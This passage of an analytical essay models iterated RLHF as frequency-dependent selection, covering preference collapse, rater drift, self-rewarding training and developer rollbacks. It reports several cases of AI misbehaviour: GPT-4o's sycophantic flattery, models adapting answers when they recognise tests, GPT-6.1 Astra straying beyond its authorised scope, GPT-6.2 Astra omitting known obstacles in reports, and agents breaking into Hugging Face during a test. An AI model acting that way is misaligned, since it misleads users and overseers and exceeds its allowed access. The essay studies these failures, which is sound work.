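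If $c$ is also 0.05, this state is no longer stable, because the second model can win 95% of comparisons by becoming misaligned too. The first model then does better by becoming aligned, the second follows, and the first becomes misaligned again, so the populations cycle. A sufficiently biased judge can still prevent training from making both models aligned, but the bias has to be extreme when errors are rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the judge must pick the first model in fewer than 10% of comparisons between two aligned responses.

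The model comes from a two-page abstract and leaves out much of RLHF. It has no reward model or KL penalty, and it has two populations, whereas ordinary training has one policy. It also assumes that the judge's bias depends on which model wrote the response, although raters usually don't know this. A bias towards a recognisable style could have a similar effect, but only if the models kept their different styles during training.

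### The reference policy is a different kind of anchor

A KL penalty to a fixed reference policy also limits the effect of the policy's current outputs, but it is not a human anchor. The reference policy's probabilities come from earlier training, not from raters' judgements of the responses.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show how the two can conflict. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ the odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two responses, which gives odds of 1.5. The first response's share after training is then:

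| Share under the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

Only an even reference with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. In the top row with $\beta = 1$, the policy almost never gives the response that most raters prefer. In the bottom row, the response that 40% of raters prefer almost disappears. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the near-elimination of minority preferences, and point out that it can happen even when the reward model represents raters' preferences perfectly.

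Weakening the penalty reduces the influence of the reference policy but doesn't restore the raters' proportions. With an even reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that the optimal policy in effect raises the raters' proportions to the power $1/\beta$, often the 10th or even the 100th power. A 2026 survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case with no penalty, in which the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. The term therefore covers two causes that need different remedies. A stronger penalty helps when the reward dominates but makes the collapse worse when the reference policy causes it.

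In experiments with two small language models, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses and found that the reference policy often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because longer texts usually have much lower probabilities. This makes the result weaker evidence that training suppresses opinions, since a policy can give one exact text a tiny probability and still often express the same opinion in other words.

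Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y)$, which favours rare responses and makes the optimal policy match the raters' proportions. On its own, the bonus badly damaged the smaller model's writing. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Training still needed the reference policy to keep out nonsense, so the researchers applied the bonus only to responses with a reasonably high probability under that policy. For the larger model, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

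Matching the raters' proportions isn't always a good aim either. It makes sense for a question of taste, but if 40% of raters choose a wrong answer to a factual question, the policy should not give that answer 40% of the time.

### When raters' standards move

The human anchor is fixed only if raters would judge the same responses the same way later. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can choose one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

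For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so a changing pool of voters can't explain the whole rise. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result.

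Voters' choices between the two answers moved much less. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with a standard error of 0.13 points a month. The share had fallen in 2023, but the data contain few votes from those months. If raters become harsher about every response by the same amount, the change doesn't affect training on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. It would affect training on labels such as "acceptable", because labels from 2023 and 2024 would reflect different standards.

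The drift may have happened because voters got used to better models, but the average model quality on the site rose almost exactly in step with time, so the data can't separate this effect from other gradual changes. The voters were also volunteers who saw many companies' models, whereas raters in iterated RLHF may spend weeks reading a single policy's outputs.

People's broader wishes seem more stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of participants agreed in 2025 that a statement they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. But someone who still wants honest, concise answers can judge a particular answer differently than before. Participants also saw their old statements before responding, which may have encouraged them to agree.

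Whether drift creates frequency dependence depends on how it affects different responses. In an example with only A and C and no win-rate term, A leads by 0.1 in human score. If raters come to like what they see often, so that a response's score rises by 0.2 times its share, A and C can each resist the other once established, and the one that is common enough at the start takes over. This also happens in the model by Wei and colleagues in which tastes drift towards the generator's outputs. If raters tire of what they see often, so that a response's score falls by 0.2 times its share, selection maintains a mixture of 75% A and 25% C.

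Factors other than the policy may also influence raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, and that collecting more labels would not average this out. They propose ways to test the idea but have no data yet. Such a bias would make the anchor wrong, but not frequency-dependent unless the policy's own responses caused the stress.

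Raters may sometimes have no settled standard that could drift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference only when asked, using cues from the question. For 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. If raters take some of their cues from the responses they are rating, the policy that wrote those responses helps create the preferences it learns from.

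A model's suggestions can influence the labels people choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with or without a language model's suggestions. People who saw the suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate language models, measured accuracy rose. The task did not involve comparing responses, but a similar effect could occur if developers show raters a model's critique before they choose.

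### When a model labels its own outputs

Self-rewarding training removes human raters from the repeated rounds altogether. The language model generates responses, evaluates them itself and trains on the results. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which a response's reward is $\log \pi_t(y)$, the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. The reference policy is also the current policy, so the exact update is

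$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\eta} = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\eta}$$

This is frequency dependence without an outside human standard. A response gets more reward simply for being common, the opposite of the bonus that Xiao and colleagues add for rare responses. Once any response has taken over, no rare alternative can displace it, however good the alternative is.

Suppose the three responses again start with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, each round squares the shares and rescales them. The first response's share rises to 0.78, 0.94 and then 0.996 over three rounds. This response had the lowest reward in the earlier example.

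Fu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the influence of the starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. They mean the influence of its initial confidence, which they measure by $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. Their theorem limits how often the final policy gives its own favourite answer a probability below a chosen level. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each is proportional to

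$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{T-1}}}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the sequence gives its favourite answer on any prompt. The second term does shrink exponentially. But the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the second term is never larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore reduce the expression by at most half, and a starting model with low confidence still affects the first term through $c$.

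A confident policy meets the theorem's criterion for success whether or not its answer is right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. With exact updates, the starting model's favourite answer stays the favourite in every round, so the model's influence on which answer wins does not fade. Sampling errors or shared weights could change the favourite in practice, but the reward does not favour a better one.

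Self-rewarding can still raise a model's accuracy if the right answer is already the most likely one on most prompts, because it concentrates probability on that answer. Methods in which the model grades written answers may also do better than this theory suggests, because a model can sometimes recognise a mistake that it often makes. Its grading then keeps some of the human standards from earlier training, but no new human judgements correct the grading if it changes.

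The longer a model trains on its own probabilities, the harder it becomes for human judgement to change the result. Suppose developers add a human score to the self-reward in the example with $\eta = 1$. At the start, the third response is one-sixth as likely as the first, so it gains on the first only if its human score is higher by more than $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. This threshold rises to about 3.6 after one round of pure self-rewarding and 7.2 after two.

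## What does it change that designers can intervene?

Developers of language models decide how many rounds to run and can change the reward, whereas the definition of an ESS takes the payoffs as given and the convergence theorems put no limit on how long selection runs. Developers can restart the policy (which Wolf and colleagues found robust), change the instructions to raters, add a term to the reward, or withdraw a model after release. They can also combine the reward models from all rounds by averaging their scores or using the lowest score. Each choice defines a different process, possibly with different fixed points, and developers can switch between them from one round to the next.

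### Stopping before the process settles

In the earlier example of responses A, B and C, A is the most common at the start, B leads with 38% after the first step, and C eventually takes over if each step resets the reference policy. A developer who stopped after the first step would release a policy that gives B more often than A or C.

Such a mixture would not last in a wild population, because selection would continue. A released model keeps its weights until developers change them, so its behaviour can stay the same for months even if it is far from a fixed point. Only further training would show whether it is near one.

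Developers also have good reason to stop early. If quality rises and then falls because of overoptimisation, the best version is at the peak. Quality is briefly flat there, but the policy is still changing, and the fixed point comes later in training, when quality is lower.

In the year after launching GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and often combined many small changes that developers had first tested separately. Because the training procedure changed between releases, the series doesn't show where the model's behavior would have settled under any one procedure.

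### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing one such update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

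The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users rate one answer at a time instead of comparing two, so this was not iterated RLHF in the strict sense, but their reactions to the model's answers still helped to train a later version. Other changes included better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes give better ratings to agreeable answers.

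A simple calculation shows how separate tests could miss the problem. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 1 in reward, the reference policy gives both equal probability, and $\beta = 0.2$. Three changes each reduce the lead by 0.4:

| Changes made | Candid answer's lead | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 99% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 95% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 73% |
| All three | −0.2 | 27% |

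Each change causes a drop of about 4 percentage points when tested alone, but all three together cause a drop of 72. These numbers are invented because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the actual weights.

OpenAI tested the combined update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test partly relied on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If that feedback favoured flattery, the test and the reward would both be biased towards it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had reacted well.

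*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI had published earlier that week, explains the problem slightly differently. It says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This may hint at frequency dependence. If users enjoy an occasional compliment but tire of constant ones, flattery's true value falls as it becomes more common, and ratings of single answers could fail to reflect that drop. Neither account provides data to test this possibility.

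Users in the A/B test had liked the new version, so the rollback was not a failed invasion. OpenAI restored the old version because it judged both by a different standard.

### Changing the payoffs in response to a trend

OpenAI also changed the standard for later versions. In its first account, it planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and to adjust training to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its second, it added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

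This differs from frequency dependence, in which a fixed rule determines how each response's reward varies with the mixture. Here the developers replaced the rule because they disliked how it was changing the model. An ESS under the old rule need not be one under the new rule. In the earlier model that combines a human score with a win rate, response A is an ESS when the win rate's weight is below 3/8. If developers raise that weight from 0.3 to 0.5 between rounds, C can invade, even though neither the policy nor any rater's opinion has changed.

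In 2026 OpenAI also intervened while models were still in training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that on 28 August the company restarted a large run it had kept on hold. In late September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

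### The comparison with breeding

Designers' decisions resemble artificial selection more closely than natural selection. A breeder chooses which traits to select for, decides which animals reproduce, and can discard a whole line. A dog breed persists because people keep selecting for it, whether or not it could compete with other dogs if people stopped.

Developers select at two levels. Within a training run, the reward changes how common each response is. Between runs, people choose among whole models, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o. Developers can discard a model and still build on its ancestor. OpenAI planned to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that cites the Wall Street Journal. A breeder can similarly abandon a line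 and return to the parent stock. But developers can also bring back an exact copy of an earlier model, which a breeder who keeps only living animals can't do.

Frequency dependence remains even when a breeder sets the selection criterion. A caged hen may lay more eggs by bullying its cagemates, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers may end up with more aggressive hens. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole groups of caged hens by their combined performance. Within a few generations, far fewer hens died and egg production rose. The hens still affected one another, but the criterion now included the harm each did to its cagemates. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction is a similar change, because it would count effects of an answer that an immediate rating misses.

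### Adding the developers to the equations

If developers intervene according to a predictable rule, the theory can still cover the process. We can add the rule to the equations and study the enlarged system. Its state includes the current policy and any past information the rule uses, such as the last saved version. A policy that is only a stopping point of training can then be a fixed point of the enlarged system.

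Suppose each round of training adds 1 to the log odds of a flattering answer. Users complain about 5% of flattering answers and never about candid ones. The developers restore the previous version whenever complaints exceed 0.5% of all answers, which happens when more than 10% of answers are flattering:

| Round | Flattering answers after training | Complaints | Decision | Flattering answers after the decision |
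|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 0.05% | | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.13% | keep | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.35% | keep | 6.9% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.84% | roll back | 6.9% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 0.84% | roll back | 6.9% |

Every later round ends the same way. The rule keeps flattery from taking over but doesn't eliminate it, so 6.9% of the answers stay flattering indefinitely.

The 6.9% figure depends on the starting share. Any share between about 3.9% and 10% is a fixed point, because one more round would push it over the limit. If a disturbance moves the share from 6.9% to 7.5%, it stays at 7.5%. Shares below this range rise into it, but they don't all converge on the same point.

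This recovers part of the analogy because the rule makes the success of flattery depend on how common it is, even though the reward for flattery is constant in this example. Predators that concentrate on the most common kind of prey have a similar effect. We can also use the enlarged system to make a testable prediction about where the fault will settle.

Enlarging the system does not guarantee it will settle. Suppose the developers keep the new version but add a penalty for the next round whenever complaints exceed the limit, and remove it when complaints fall below the limit. If the log odds rise by 1 in a round without the penalty and fall by 1 in a round with it, the share alternates between 6.9% and 16.9% forever.

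### Faults that stay below the threshold

More generally, if users complain about a faulty answer with probability $c$ and the complaint limit is $K$, the rollback rule keeps the fault's share at or below $K/c$. For flattery this is $0.5\%/5\%$, or 10%. Suppose a policy's only fault is a subtle error that users notice and report once in a thousand answers. If raters slightly prefer answers with the error, training can spread it to every answer. Complaints would still reach only 0.1%, so the rule would never trigger a rollback.

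The rule doesn't depend on how harmful an error is. A harmless mannerism that annoys users can trigger a rollback, while a dangerous mistake they can't detect does not. The rule can also make faults harder to notice. If the developers retrain with small variations after each rollback and release the first version that passes, a version that flatters subtly is more likely to pass than one that flatters openly.

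Better tests lower the threshold for the faults they measure. But repeated fixed tests cover only known risks, and models can recognise test patterns and adapt their answers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's description of its methods. OpenAI therefore also monitors real use and uses AI agents to search for violations.

Developers may also know about a fault and release the model anyway. According to OpenAI's system card, a safety report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. OpenAI evidently considered the remaining fault acceptable, though this doesn't show that it used a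 numerical limit.

### Decisions that no fixed rule describes

We can use the enlarged system to predict an intervention only if we know the designers' rule in advance. Afterwards, we can find a rule to fit any series of decisions. Before May 2025, an observer might have inferred that OpenAI releases an update when its offline evaluations and A/B tests look good. That rule fits the launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o, but it would have predicted later launches poorly, because OpenAI responded to the sycophancy by letting qualitative concerns override good test results.

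We could add a second rule for how the first one changes, such as "after every failure, add a test for it". OpenAI did add tests for sycophancy. But we can't predict the next failure from this rule, so we can't use it to specify the next set of payoffs.

The events of August 2026 were partly predictable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards, so someone who knew it could have expected restrictions of some kind. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, the company said that its restrictions on the unreleased Astra model earlier that month followed the framework. But on 18 August OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and that it would revise the framework, which had no formula for how it should be revised.

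Some foresight can be part of a fixed rule. Developers who saw flattery rise from 2.7% to 6.9% could extrapolate to 16.9% and stop before releasing that version. The optimistic learning rule described earlier extrapolates win rates in a similar way. People can also act on information outside the system's state, such as a security report or a new argument about what a model might soon be able to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to "the new level of capabilities in front of us" when explaining the August pause, as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The pause was also a reaction to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

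The replicator equation does not include what a response leads to later. Developers can remove a response because they expect it to cause harm. If they are right, removing it prevents the harm, so a rule estimated only from past harms and how developers reacted to them would miss the reason for the decision.
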